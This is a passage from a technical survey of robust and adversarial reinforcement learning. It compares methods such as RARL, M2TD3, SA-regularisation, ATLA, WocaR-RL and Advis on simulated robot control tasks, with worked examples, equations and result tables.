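|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | Pendulum | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | Torso and both feet | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | Centre of the body | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
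| Hopper | Foot | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 3,590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | Both feet | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |

The two methods' best policies differ little on three of the tasks. RARL's advantage is clearer in the average over all 50 runs, which was higher on every task except the easy pendulum. RARL policies also kept more of their return when Pinto and colleagues changed masses and friction. In the test closest to a worst case, they froze each policy and trained a new adversary against it, and RARL again did better. Both methods ran for the same number of iterations, but RARL's adversary needs its own episodes, so the methods did not use equal amounts of simulation.

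The learned disturbances made physical sense. Hopper's adversary pushed horizontally against the robot's motion while it was in the air. When the robot was on the ground, the adversary pushed upwards, which reduces friction.

### Action-robust training

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary interfere only with the agent's actions. A single number $\alpha$ then defines the uncertainty set. In the probabilistic variant, the adversary replaces the agent's action with probability $\alpha$. If $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_P[V(s')]$, the robust Bellman equation is

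$$V(s) = (1-\alpha)\max_a Q(s,a) + \alpha \min_{\bar a} Q(s,\bar a).$$

This solves a robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains the dynamics $(1-\alpha)P(\cdot \mid s,a) + \alpha P^{\nu}(\cdot \mid s)$ for every adversary policy $\nu$, with the rewards mixed in the same way. It is a contamination set whose contaminating distribution can reach only states that some action leads to. The penalty therefore depends on how dangerous the worst available action is, and the problem, unlike ordinary contamination (section 2), doesn't reduce to one with a shorter horizon.

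Suppose a shortcut runs beside a drop for five steps and leads to a goal worth 10, with no discounting. If the adversary replaces each action with probability $\alpha = 0.1$ and uses it to push the agent over the edge, the agent gets past the drop with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, so the shortcut is worth 5.9. A detour worth 8 is better, though an agent trained without the adversary would take the shortcut. The worst replacement action is the same whatever the agent chooses, so some deterministic policy is optimal.

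In the noisy variant, the adversary always interferes, and the simulator executes $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar a$. The corresponding robust MDP allows any distribution of $\bar a$ in each state, which makes its uncertainty set s-rectangular, so the agent may gain by randomising. For example, suppose actions range from $-1$ to 1, the reward is the absolute value of the executed action, and $\alpha = 0.1$. An agent that always chooses 1 gets 0.8, because the adversary chooses $-1$. An agent that tosses a coin between 1 and $-1$ gets 0.9 on average, provided the adversary chooses before it sees the toss.

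For the probabilistic variant, Tessler and colleagues prove that a tabular algorithm converges. In each round, the algorithm computes the agent's best response to the current adversary, then moves the adversary's policy a fraction $\eta$ of the way towards its own one-step best response. Each round multiplies the error bound by $1 - \eta + \gamma\eta$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this factor is 0.99 for $\eta = 1$ and 0.999 for $\eta = 0.1$, so the smaller step needs about ten times as many rounds to reach the same bound.

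The neural version extends DDPG with a second deterministic network $\bar\mu$ for the adversary. Its critic estimates the value of the two players' joint behaviour, which in the probabilistic variant satisfies

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\alpha)\,Q(s',\mu(s')) + \alpha\,Q(s',\bar\mu(s'))\big].$$

In the noisy variant, the bracketed term is $Q$ evaluated at the blended action. Training uses gradient ascent on the critic's value for the agent's network and gradient descent for the adversary's. Both networks are deterministic, so the agent can't represent the coin toss in the example.

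Tessler and colleagues tuned the method on Hopper with five seeds per setting, testing on unseen body masses without an adversary. The probabilistic variant did best with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.15, and they chose 0.1 with ten agent updates per adversary update. The noisy variant's performance varied erratically with small changes in its settings. On most other MuJoCo tasks, both variants beat DDPG under changed masses and random action noise, and even without disturbances. These tests measure generalisation rather than worst-case return over the action-robust set.

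The probabilistic variant did worse than DDPG on InvertedPendulum, perhaps because an adversary at $\alpha = 0.1$ is too strong for an agent that has to balance a pole. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also found this variant lacking in robustness, in a comparison with its own method.

### M2TD3: searching for the worst parameters through the critic

The adversary in M2TD3 chooses simulator parameters $\omega$, such as friction or mass, that stay fixed for the episode. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues give the critic these parameters as an extra input, but not the policy. The critic minimises the average of

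$$\big(r + \gamma\,Q(s',\mu(s'),\omega) - Q(s,a,\omega)\big)^2.$$

The policy and an estimate $\hat\omega$ of the worst parameters then share one objective, which the policy raises and the adversary lowers:

$$J(\mu,\hat\omega) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\big[Q(s,\mu(s),\hat\omega)\big].$$

Training repeats the following steps:

1. Draw $\omega$ and keep it for one episode, storing it with every transition.
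2. Update the critic after each step.
3. At regular intervals, move the policy up the gradient of $J$ and $\hat\omega$ down it at the same time.

Early in training, $\omega$ is sampled uniformly from the allowed range so that the critic learns about the whole range. Later episodes concentrate on the values suspected to be worst.

The states in $J$ come from stored episodes with many different parameters. A parameter value that soon topples the robot may look harmless if the robot is upright in most of these states. $J$ matches the intended objective only when the sampled parameters concentrate on $\hat\omega$, but by then the critic receives little new data about other parameter values.

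Tanabe and colleagues trained ten policies on each of 19 MuJoCo tasks and recorded the lowest mean return over a grid of parameters. In the table, M2-DDPG is their method built on DDPG instead of the newer TD3. M3DDPG assumes the worst parameters at every step. The RARL column shows a version of RARL adapted to choose parameters instead of forces.

| Task, one uncertain parameter | M2TD3 | Domain randomisation (TD3) | M2-DDPG | M3DDPG | RARL (DDPG) |
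|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,840 | 3,510 | 1,280 | 490 | −1,240 |
| InvertedPendulum | 822 | 318 | 649 | 109 | 153 |
| Walker | 2,830 | 2,190 | 1,190 | 890 | 90 |
| Small Hopper | 2,880 | 3,420 | 1,400 | 1,390 | 510 |

M2TD3 beat domain randomisation on this worst-case score in 13 of the 19 tasks, while domain randomisation had the higher average return in 13. The three methods based on DDPG give the fairest comparison of adversaries. M2-DDPG beat RARL on all 19 tasks and beat M3DDPG on 17. The result against M3DDPG supports keeping the adversary's choice fixed throughout an episode when the real parameter is also fixed.

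### Why alternating updates can cycle

Gradient methods have good convergence guarantees for some games in which the return is concave in the agent's parameters and convex in the adversary's. The return doesn't have this property when the players are neural networks, and the property doesn't always guarantee convergence. For example, in the game $f(x,y) = xy$, the agent changes $x$ to raise $f$ and the adversary changes $y$ to lower it. With a step size of 0.5, the updates are $x \leftarrow x + 0.5y$ and $y \leftarrow y - 0.5x$, and they don't converge to the solution $x = y = 0$ unless they start there. This is also true of the alternating version, in which the adversary's update uses the agent's new $x$.

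| Round | Alternating $(x, y)$ | Simultaneous $(x, y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (1, −0.50) | (1, −0.50) |
| 2 | (0.75, −0.88) | (0.75, −1.00) |
| 3 | (0.31, −1.03) | (0.25, −1.38) |
| 4 | (−0.20, −0.93) | (−0.44, −1.50) |

The alternating updates circle the solution and return close to their starting point after about 12 rounds. The simultaneous updates spiral away from the solution, and by then are 3.8 times as far from it as when they started. During training, this would look like an agent that keeps learning to resist the latest push and forgetting how to resist the previous one.

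Solving each player's problem fully before switching to the other can diverge where simultaneous gradient steps converge. Tanabe and colleagues give the example $y^2 - x^2 + \beta xy$, where the agent's best response is $x = \beta y/2$ and the adversary's is $y = -\beta x/2$. With $\beta = 3$ and a start at $x = 1$, alternating best responses give $y = -1.5$, $x = -2.25$, $y = 3.375$ and so on, moving away from the solution at $x = y = 0$. Simultaneous gradient steps of size 0.1 reduce the distance to the solution by about 15% per step, because the squared terms damp the rotation caused by the $\beta xy$ term.

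Training can also stall if the adversary settles on a disturbance that is worse for the agent than similar ones but not the worst overall. The agent then trains against that disturbance instead of the worst one.

### When RARL destabilises a linear system

Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied RARL on linear systems with quadratic costs, where they could compute exact gradients and the solution. Their example has one state variable:

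$$x_{t+1} = 2.7x_t - 0.45u_t - 0.15w_t, \qquad \text{cost per step} = x_t^2 + u_t^2 - 2.0736\,w_t^2.$$

The agent chooses $u = -Kx$ to lower the total cost, and the adversary chooses $w = -Lx$ to raise it. The disturbance has no hard limit, but the adversary is penalized for making it larger. These choices multiply the state by $2.7 + 0.45K + 0.15L$ at each step, and the system is stable if this factor lies between $-1$ and 1. At the equilibrium, $K = -5.50$ and $L = 0.88$, so the factor is 0.36.

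Starting from $K = -4.6$ with no disturbance, the factor is 0.63, so the state dies out. With $K$ fixed, the adversary can raise $L$ towards 2.47, where the factor reaches 1 and the state no longer dies out. The adversary still gains about $9.5x^2$ per step there, so the total cost grows without limit. Its problem therefore has no solution, and its gradient updates drive the system towards instability.

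Training can also fail from a better starting point. From $K = -6.6$, the adversary's problem does have a solution, $L = -2.56$. If the agent then optimises fully against this disturbance, the adversary's penalty is subtracted from the agent's cost, which becomes $(K^2 - 12.6)x^2$ per step. At $K = -2.92$, the factor is again 1 and the cost per step is about $-4x^2$. The agent can therefore lower its total cost without limit by letting the state persist, so it too moves towards instability.

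Zhang and colleagues restore convergence with a condition on the starting policy and a different update rule. The starting policy must keep the system stable and limit the adversary to a finite worst-case cost. In the example, if $Px^2$ is the worst-case cost from state $x$, the condition requires $2.0736 - 0.0225P > 0$. $K = -6.6$ meets the condition, with $P \approx 54.1$ and a difference of 0.86, but no such $P$ exists for $K = -4.6$.

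Their algorithm then solves the adversary's problem fully at every iteration but takes only one small natural-gradient step for the agent. With a step size of 0.01, below the initial limit of about 0.018, the first three updates take $K$ from $-6.6$ to $-6.15$, $-5.99$ and $-5.87$. Zhang and colleagues prove that each such step preserves the condition and that the agent reaches the equilibrium. They also use methods from robust control to find a suitable starting policy. From one such start, even simultaneous updates converged in their experiment.

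*Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* studies the global convergence of an actor-critic algorithm, again in a linear-quadratic case. None of these results covers neural networks, and Tessler and colleagues' experience suggests the opposite, since their agent did worse when the adversary had more updates than the agent. A neural agent may need many updates to respond to each new disturbance, whereas a linear one has few parameters to adjust. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint*, Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) note that a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable policy when a system is hard to stabilise, and they constrain training to keep the system stable.

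### Several adversaries, added noise and gradual strengthening

Keeping several adversaries stops the agent from forgetting earlier disturbances. In the game $xy$, an agent that trains against both $y = 1$ and $y = -1$ has a worst-case return of $-|x|$. Gradient steps of 0.5 then move $x$ from 1 to 0.5 and then to 0, the solution.

M2TD3 does something similar with five candidates for $\hat\omega$. Only the candidate that is currently worst affects the policy and receives an update. The algorithm replaces a candidate that comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. On InvertedPendulum with an uncertain pole mass, the worst-case score was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. The standard errors are around 100, so the benefit of several candidates over one is clearer than the benefit of ten over five.

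Langevin sampling adds random noise to each gradient step, so the players' weights keep moving through a range of policies and disturbances instead of settling on one pair. This suits games whose solution requires randomising. Results have been mixed, and Tanabe and colleagues cite reports that a DDPG agent trained this way sometimes had a lower worst-case return than its non-robust baseline.

A curriculum begins with a weak adversary and strengthens it during training. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula* (2023) does this with entropy regularisation, which rewards the adversary for acting randomly. If the adversary in the game $xy$ can choose $y = 1$ or $y = -1$, and this reward has weight $\tau$, its average push is $-\tanh(x/\tau)$. At $x = 1$, the average is $-0.10$ for $\tau = 10$ and almost exactly $-1$ for $\tau = 0.1$. Lowering $\tau$ therefore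 exposes the agent to nearly random pushes first and the full worst case later. The final objective matches the stated one only if $\tau$ gets close to zero.

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still lists instability, the non-convex objective and the neglect of risk as RARL's main limitations, and modifies the risk criterion and the critic.

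### Learned models as adversaries

A learner with a fixed dataset can't run episodes against an adversary, but it can train a model of the dynamics and make that model adversarial. RAMBO, by Rigter and colleagues (2022), starts short simulated episodes from states in the dataset. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the method adjusts the model to lower the agent's return while requiring it to keep fitting the data. The trade-off has the form

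$$\min_{\hat P} \; \lambda\,R(\pi,\hat P) - \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\big],$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the adversary and the second term penalises a poor fit. For a single decision in the running example, the data show the bad outcome 10% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the best adversarial model raises this to 17% and the expected value falls from 9 to 8.3. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it becomes 32% and the value falls to 6.8.

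Scarce data have the same effect as a larger $\lambda$. If a state-action pair appears half as often in the dataset, the penalty for misrepresenting it has half the weight. For a pair that is absent from the data, only the model's limited flexibility stops it from predicting the worst possible outcome. The agent learns to avoid such pairs, which is sensible when data are scarce. This training protects less against a later change in the real dynamics, such as a floor becoming icy, because the model must still fit the dry-floor data wherever they are plentiful. A constraint on the average fit is also not rectangular, since the model can concentrate all the allowed error on the few transitions that hurt the agent most.

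ROMB (2025) instead trains against adverse transitions from an ensemble of learned models. These models can all share an error, and then even their worst prediction is too favourable. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, robust online methods improved more on their standard counterparts than robust offline methods did.

### A learned adversary gives only an upper bound

A learned adversary searches only approximately for the worst dynamics, so if it stays within the stated limits, the agent's return against it is an upper bound on the worst-case return (section 1), apart from sampling error. The agent can look more robust than it is if the adversary gets too few updates, uses too small a network or settles in a poor local minimum. A rising return during training can mean that the agent has improved or that the adversary has not adapted to the agent's current policy.

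Widening the adversary's limits doesn't solve this. If the adversary can push harder than the motors can resist, every policy fails immediately, so all returns are similar and the agent has almost no gradient to follow. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable. *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments* (2022) points out that earlier methods assume a carefully tuned uncertainty set, and aims to train useful agents even when the adversary can choose unrealistically hard conditions.

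In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show that weak tests can overstate a controller's robustness. They trained a simple walking controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 50 kilograms, and tested it on flat ground in simulation. Four standard tests with random pushes of up to 100 newtons per axis produced no falls in 1,000 trials. A learned adversary with the same force limit made the robot fall every time.

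Part of this difference may come from timing, because the random pushes either changed at most once every two seconds or lasted 0.2 seconds, while the adversary could change its force at every control step. But a learned adversary also made the robot fall when its policy had been trained with random forces that changed five times a second, although that policy withstood larger forces than one trained without random forces. People also found the weakness hard to exploit. Three of 100 volunteers with a background in robotics made the simulated robot fall when given five minutes to push it and alter its steering commands.

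The adversary's reward mattered as much as its forces. When Shi and colleagues gave the adversary the negative of the robot's reward, as in RARL, it failed to cause falls. The robot's reward includes penalties for poor speed tracking and high torque, while a fall yields 0, so the adversary got more reward by keeping the robot walking badly. The successful adversary instead received a penalty for every step the robot stayed up and bonuses for tilting and shaking it. An engineer who cares about falls has to include them in the reward for the worst-case return to measure them.

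Fine-tuning on the attacks helped only against the attacks it included. In one experiment, the adversary could push the robot running the simple controller to only one side. After fine-tuning, a new adversary that could push to either side made the robot fall again, mostly by pushing it to the side that the first adversary could not.

Shi and colleagues also attacked a controller from the team that won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robotics competition in underground environments. Neither pushes of up to 15 newtons on its feet nor misleading speed commands made it fall, but the two together did. They then fine-tuned the controller with a 5% chance of meeting the learned adversary instead of random disturbances. Afterward, a newly trained adversary failed to make it fall, and the average tracking error changed by less than 0.01 m/s on all four terrains tested. A better adversary might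 have succeeded, so the failed attack gives only an upper bound on the controller's robustness.

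## Training against perturbed observations

The misleading speed commands in Shi and colleagues' attack changed only the input to the robot's controller, without physically pushing the robot. With a noisy sensor, a biased GPS reading or a tampered camera image, the environment likewise behaves as usual, but the agent acts on wrong information.

### The state-adversarial problem

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models perturbed observations as a state-adversarial MDP. When the true state is $s$, an attacker picks an observation $\nu(s)$ from a set $B(s)$ of nearby states. The agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s))$, but the environment still transitions from $s$ under its usual dynamics. In the MuJoCo experiments, the attacker can shift each normalised sensor reading by at most an attack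 budget $\epsilon$ (0.075 for Hopper, for example).

For a fixed policy, the best attack solves an ordinary MDP. The attacker's actions are the observations in $B(s)$, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. The worst-case value satisfies

$$V(s) = \min_{\hat s \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')\Big].$$

The right-hand side is a contraction, and any deep reinforcement learning algorithm can train an attacker.

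Finding the best policy is harder because the set of possible dynamics depends on the policy, whereas in a robust MDP the uncertainty set is fixed before the agent chooses its policy. The attacker can only make the agent act as its policy would for some observation in $B(s)$, so it has no effect on a policy that ignores its observations. Changing the response to one observation also changes what the attacker can do in every state where it can show that observation, so the agent can't optimise each state separately in the way the robust Bellman equation requires.

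Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a cycle of three states. The agent earns 1 for moving on from state 1 or for staying in state 2 or 3, and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$. The attacker can show the agent any state in place of any other.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move on from 1, stay in 2 and 3, no attacker | 100 | 100 | 100 |
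| The same policy under attack | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move on | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Toss a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Move on 10% of the time | 61 | 66 | 63 |

Only the policy that always stays earns 100 from states 2 and 3, but it earns nothing from state 1. So no stationary policy is best from every state, and robust MDP theory does not carry over directly. If the starting distribution is fixed and there are finitely many states and actions, some stationary policy has the highest worst-case return, because that return changes continuously with the action probabilities. But which policy that is depends on where episodes start. With equal chances of starting in each state, always staying averages 66.7 and moving on 10% of the time averages 63.3.

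Memory can also help. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, show that an agent facing a fixed attacker must solve a partially observable MDP, in which past observations and actions carry information about the true state. In a small gridworld, a controller with eight memory states almost cancelled the effect of an attacker that had repeatedly driven a memoryless policy into a trap, although the attacker could not adapt to the new controller.

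### Limiting how much the policy can change

SA-regularisation penalises changes in the action distribution. Zhang and colleagues prove in the 2020 paper that an attacker can lower a policy's value by at most

$$2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]\,r_{\max}\,\max_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\big),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward and $D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance. At $\gamma = 0.99$, with rewards between 0 and 1, the factor in front is about 19,800. The bound is then informative only if the action distributions differ by less than about 0.005, so it motivates the penalty without certifying a trained policy.

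For PPO with normally distributed actions, mean $\mu(s)$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the penalty is

$$\frac12 \sum_s \max_{\hat s \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big),$$

summed over visited states. The gradient of the inner problem is zero at $\hat s = s$, so a gradient search needs added noise to get started. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, report that the original code made this noise far too small early in training and that later codebases inherited the error. The alternative is convex relaxation, which passes the whole ball through the network layer by layer and returns a lower and an upper bound on each output. These bounds hold for every observation in the ball but can be wider than the true range.

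On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with 376 state variables, the strongest of five attacks cut PPO's return from 5,271 to 884. With SA-regularisation, the return fell only from 6,624 to 6,074. On Hopper, the regularised agent's return still fell from 3,523 to 1,403. Attacking the observations in half of the training steps worked much worse and left the Hopper agent with a return of 174 even without an attack.

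An agent with a smooth policy can still walk too close to a cliff, where a small change in action causes a fall. Stronger regularisation does not necessarily fix this. In the 2021 experiments, the largest penalty tested on Hopper reduced the return without attacks to 1,436.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces RADIAL, which puts bounds on the network's outputs into the training loss. For Q-learning, it penalises overlap between the possible values of the chosen action and those of worse actions. Overlap with a much worse action counts more, since confusing two nearly equal actions does little harm. For PPO, RADIAL uses each action's advantage, which is how much better the action is than the policy's average. When computing the loss, it gives actions with a positive advantage the lowest probability that the bounds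 allow, and the others the highest. The advantages come from unattacked episodes, so the loss does not account for later attacks.

### Learning the attacker or its effect on value

ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), from Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, alternates between training the agent and training an attacker, as RARL does, and can cycle in the same way (section 8). Its attacker changes the agent's observations instead of applying forces. The table gives the return of the agent with median robustness out of 21 training runs, under the strongest of six types of attack.

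| Task | PPO | SA-regularisation | ATLA | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and SA-regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 636 | 1,076 | 976 | 1,224 | 1,772 |
| Walker2d | 1,086 | 2,908 | 2,213 | 3,219 | 3,239 |
| Ant | −872 | 2,511 | 33 | 716 | 3,765 |
| HalfCheetah | −660 | 3,028 | 2,170 | 2,485 | 4,806 |

In Zhang and colleagues' figures, SA-regularisation outperforms ATLA without memory on Hopper and Walker2d, although they write the opposite. Combining ATLA with SA-regularisation did best on every task, which suggests that smoothing the network and training against an attacker address different weaknesses.

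ATLA's attacker has to output a complete observation, which has 111 coordinates in Ant. In PA-ATLA, by Sun and colleagues, the attacker outputs a target action for the agent instead. PA-ATLA then uses a gradient step to search the ball for an observation that pushes the policy towards that action. The attacker therefore learns to output far fewer numbers.

WocaR-RL, by Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, replaces the attacker with a second critic. Let $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s,\pi)$ be the set of actions that some observation in $B(s)$ would make the policy take. The critic $\underline{Q}$ learns from ordinary transitions with the target

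$$y = r + \gamma \min_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s',\pi)} \underline{Q}(s',\hat a).$$

The attacker chooses after the next state is known, so one sampled next state gives an unbiased target and avoids the double-sampling problem. Output bounds give a set that contains $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}$ and may also include actions that no attacker can induce, so the exact solution is a lower bound on the worst-case value.

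The neural version loses this guarantee because it searches for the minimum with 50 gradient steps, which can miss it, and because unattacked episodes contain little evidence about where the induced actions lead. According to Andam and colleagues, the original code also computes the set with a budget of 0.01 on every task, although tests on these tasks commonly use 0.05 to 0.15.

WocaR-RL trains the policy to choose actions that score well with both critics. It adds SA-regularisation weighted by how much a bad action could reduce the return in each state, although Andam and colleagues found that the published code leaves out these weights. On Walker2d, Liang and colleagues report a worst-case return 20% above PA-ATLA's with about half as many training samples.

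### Adversarial importance sampling

Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis, needs neither an attacker nor a second critic. It estimates the return under attack by reweighting unattacked episodes. Each round of training works as follows:

1. Collect complete episodes with the current policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and estimate the advantage of every action taken.
2. Use convex relaxation to find bounds $\underline\mu(s)$ and $\overline\mu(s)$ on the mean action in every visited state.
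3. Give each action $a$ a worst-case density $\pi^{\text{wc}}(a \mid s)$ by RADIAL's rule. If the advantage is positive, place the mean of the normal distribution at the point within the bounds farthest from $a$. Otherwise place it at the nearest point.
4. Multiply the density ratios along the episode and estimate the return under attack from $N$ episodes $\tau_i$:

$$\rho_t = \prod_{k=0}^{t} \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_k \mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k \mid s_k)}, \qquad \hat J = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^N \rho_{T-1}(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i).$$

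5. Add a robustness loss to the ordinary PPO loss and update the policy.

If $J$ is the unattacked return and $\hat J$ is the estimated return under attack, the robustness loss can be $-\hat J$, $(J-\hat J)^2$ or $\max(0, J-\hat J)$. Minimising the first maximises $\hat J$. Minimising the second makes the two returns similar, even if this means lowering $J$. The third penalises only a drop under attack, so it is zero when $\hat J$ exceeds $J$.

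The products in step 4 have the same problem as those in section 6. If an attack shifts the mean action by half a standard deviation at every step, the mean squared weight reaches about 270,000 after 50 steps. Advis therefore computes the estimate over short windows of consecutive steps. It also raises the attack budget gradually from zero to its full value over the first 75% of training, which keeps $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ close to the current policy at first.

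Better estimators reduce the variance further. A per-decision estimator weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step, since later actions can't affect it. A weighted estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes. The version that combines them is

$$\hat J = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\, \frac{\sum_i \rho_t(\tau_i)\,r_t^i}{\sum_j \rho_t(\tau_j)}.$$

### What the estimate measures

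Andam and colleagues describe their estimators of worst-case performance as unbiased or, for the weighted versions, consistent (the error vanishes as the number of episodes grows). This holds for the performance of the surrogate policy $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ when the weights cover whole episodes and the advantages are exact. But it may be impossible for any attacker to make the agent behave like $\pi^{\text{wc}}$.

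In a one-step example, the policy draws its action from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Actions between −1 and 1 earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. An attacker can move the mean anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

| | Weight on good actions | Weight on bad actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| Strongest possible attack | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
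| Surrogate $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ | 0.48 | 0.62 | 1.10 |

A real attacker has to choose one mean before the agent draws its action. The surrogate uses a different mean depending on which action is drawn, so its weights don't sum to 1. The true worst-case return is 0.62, and the surrogate's expected estimate is 0.48.

The estimate can also be too high. If every action earned 10 more, the true worst case would be 10.62, but the expected estimate would be 11.49, higher than the unattacked return of 10.68. The loss $\max(0, J-\hat J)$ would then typically be zero and would not improve robustness. With many samples, a weighted estimator corrects the total and gives 10.44, which is again too low. This correction may partly explain why the weighted estimators generally did better in Andam and colleagues' tests.

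Convex relaxation adds to the mismatch because the bounds can include mean actions that no observation in the ball produces. With several motors, for example, one observation may push the first motor to its limit and another may push the second to its limit, but no single observation does both.

The surrogate can also underestimate the harm an attack does over several steps, because it scores actions by their advantage without an attacker. In the section 8 example, stepping onto the shortcut beside the drop has a high advantage when there is no attacker, so the surrogate makes that step less likely. A real attacker might instead lure the agent onto the shortcut and then push it over the edge. The surrogate's estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on the worst-case return in general.

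The practical version differs from the unbiased one in other ways. Restarting the weights with each window leaves out how earlier attacks would have changed the states the agent reaches. One option is to carry the weights over from the previous window, but then their variance grows again. Noise in the advantages also affects the weights, because an action that turned out badly by chance gets the higher density. Even if $\hat J$ is unbiased, the squared loss is biased, because its expected value is the true squared difference plus the variance of $\hat J$.

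### Advis on MuJoCo

Andam and colleagues trained six robust methods with PPO for two million steps on each of three tasks, using the same small network and three random seeds. They tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers. Each table cell shows the return without an attack, then the lowest return under any attacker.

| Method | HalfCheetah, $\epsilon = 0.15$ | Hopper, $\epsilon = 0.075$ | Walker2d, $\epsilon = 0.05$ |
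|---|---|---|---|
| SA-regularisation | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis had the best worst-case return on all three tasks. Its lead over RADIAL on HalfCheetah is only 2%, well within the reported standard deviations. Its leads on Hopper and Walker2d are larger, but its return on those tasks is lower when nobody attacks. On Walker2d, SA-regularisation does better than Advis when the average includes more than the worst 2% of attackers.

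The baselines may be stronger than the table suggests. Andam and colleagues tested each method without the SA-regularisation that earlier work added to it. In the 2021 experiments, adding it nearly doubled the return under attack of ATLA with memory on HalfCheetah. They also selected the final settings using the same attackers that produced the reported scores, which favours methods with more settings to try. Advis had 135 combinations, not counting the choice of loss and estimator, compared with at most 72 for SA-regularisation and RADIAL.

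No single loss was best on every task. When Andam and colleagues replaced PPO with A3C, another actor-critic algorithm, Advis again led on all three tasks under one type of attack, though its lead on Hopper was only 996 to 992. On Walker2d, doubling the usual attack budget $\epsilon$ to 0.1 cut Advis's return under that type of attack from 3,190 to 910.

### Weak attacks and changes outside the ball

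A small ball around each observation excludes many common changes to an image. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) finds that policies trained with SA-regularisation or RADIAL were less robust than ordinarily trained policies to changes in brightness, contrast or rotation. Such changes can alter every pixel by far more than the training budget and still leave the scene recognisable to a person.

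Worst-case training also lowers return when attacks are weak or absent, as Advis's results on Hopper show. *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) trains several policies that suit different attackers. During deployment, the method picks one at random for each episode, gradually favouring those that have earned more reward. With five policies, it takes about 3,200 episodes before the paper's bound guarantees that the average return trails that of the best of the five by less than 10% of the maximum return.

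They also prove that no algorithm can efficiently learn to match the best possible policy against every sequence of attackers, even if the attacker has only two observations to choose from in each state. In their hard case, the attacker makes the learner confuse states that have very different dynamics and rewards, so the result may not apply to small sensor errors on a robot.

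## Budgeting samples, updates and computing time

Robust training can need more samples or computation than ordinary training because it may take more environment steps, draw several next states for each backup, use gradient steps for the inner minimisation, or train extra networks. Proven sample bounds are little help in setting a budget. They describe how sample requirements grow, as with the $\varepsilon^{-6}$ rate for chi-square sets (section 4), but are far too loose to predict how many samples a particular run will need.

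### What each method adds

The table compares each method with an ordinary agent that makes the same number of updates from the same amount of data. "Dataset" means the method takes no environment steps during training, and $m$ is a user-chosen number of next states. Inner steps are per agent update.

| Method family | Environment steps | Next states per backup | Inner steps | Extra networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
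| Contamination with a known lowest value; penalty on critic weights | 1× | 1 | None | None |
| Total variation with a fitted dual (RFQI) | Dataset | 1 | 1,000 | Dual |
| One-transition chi-square or KL objectives | 1× or dataset | 1 | About 5 in the pendulum test | $\tau$ and $u$, or $\eta$ and $\nu$ |
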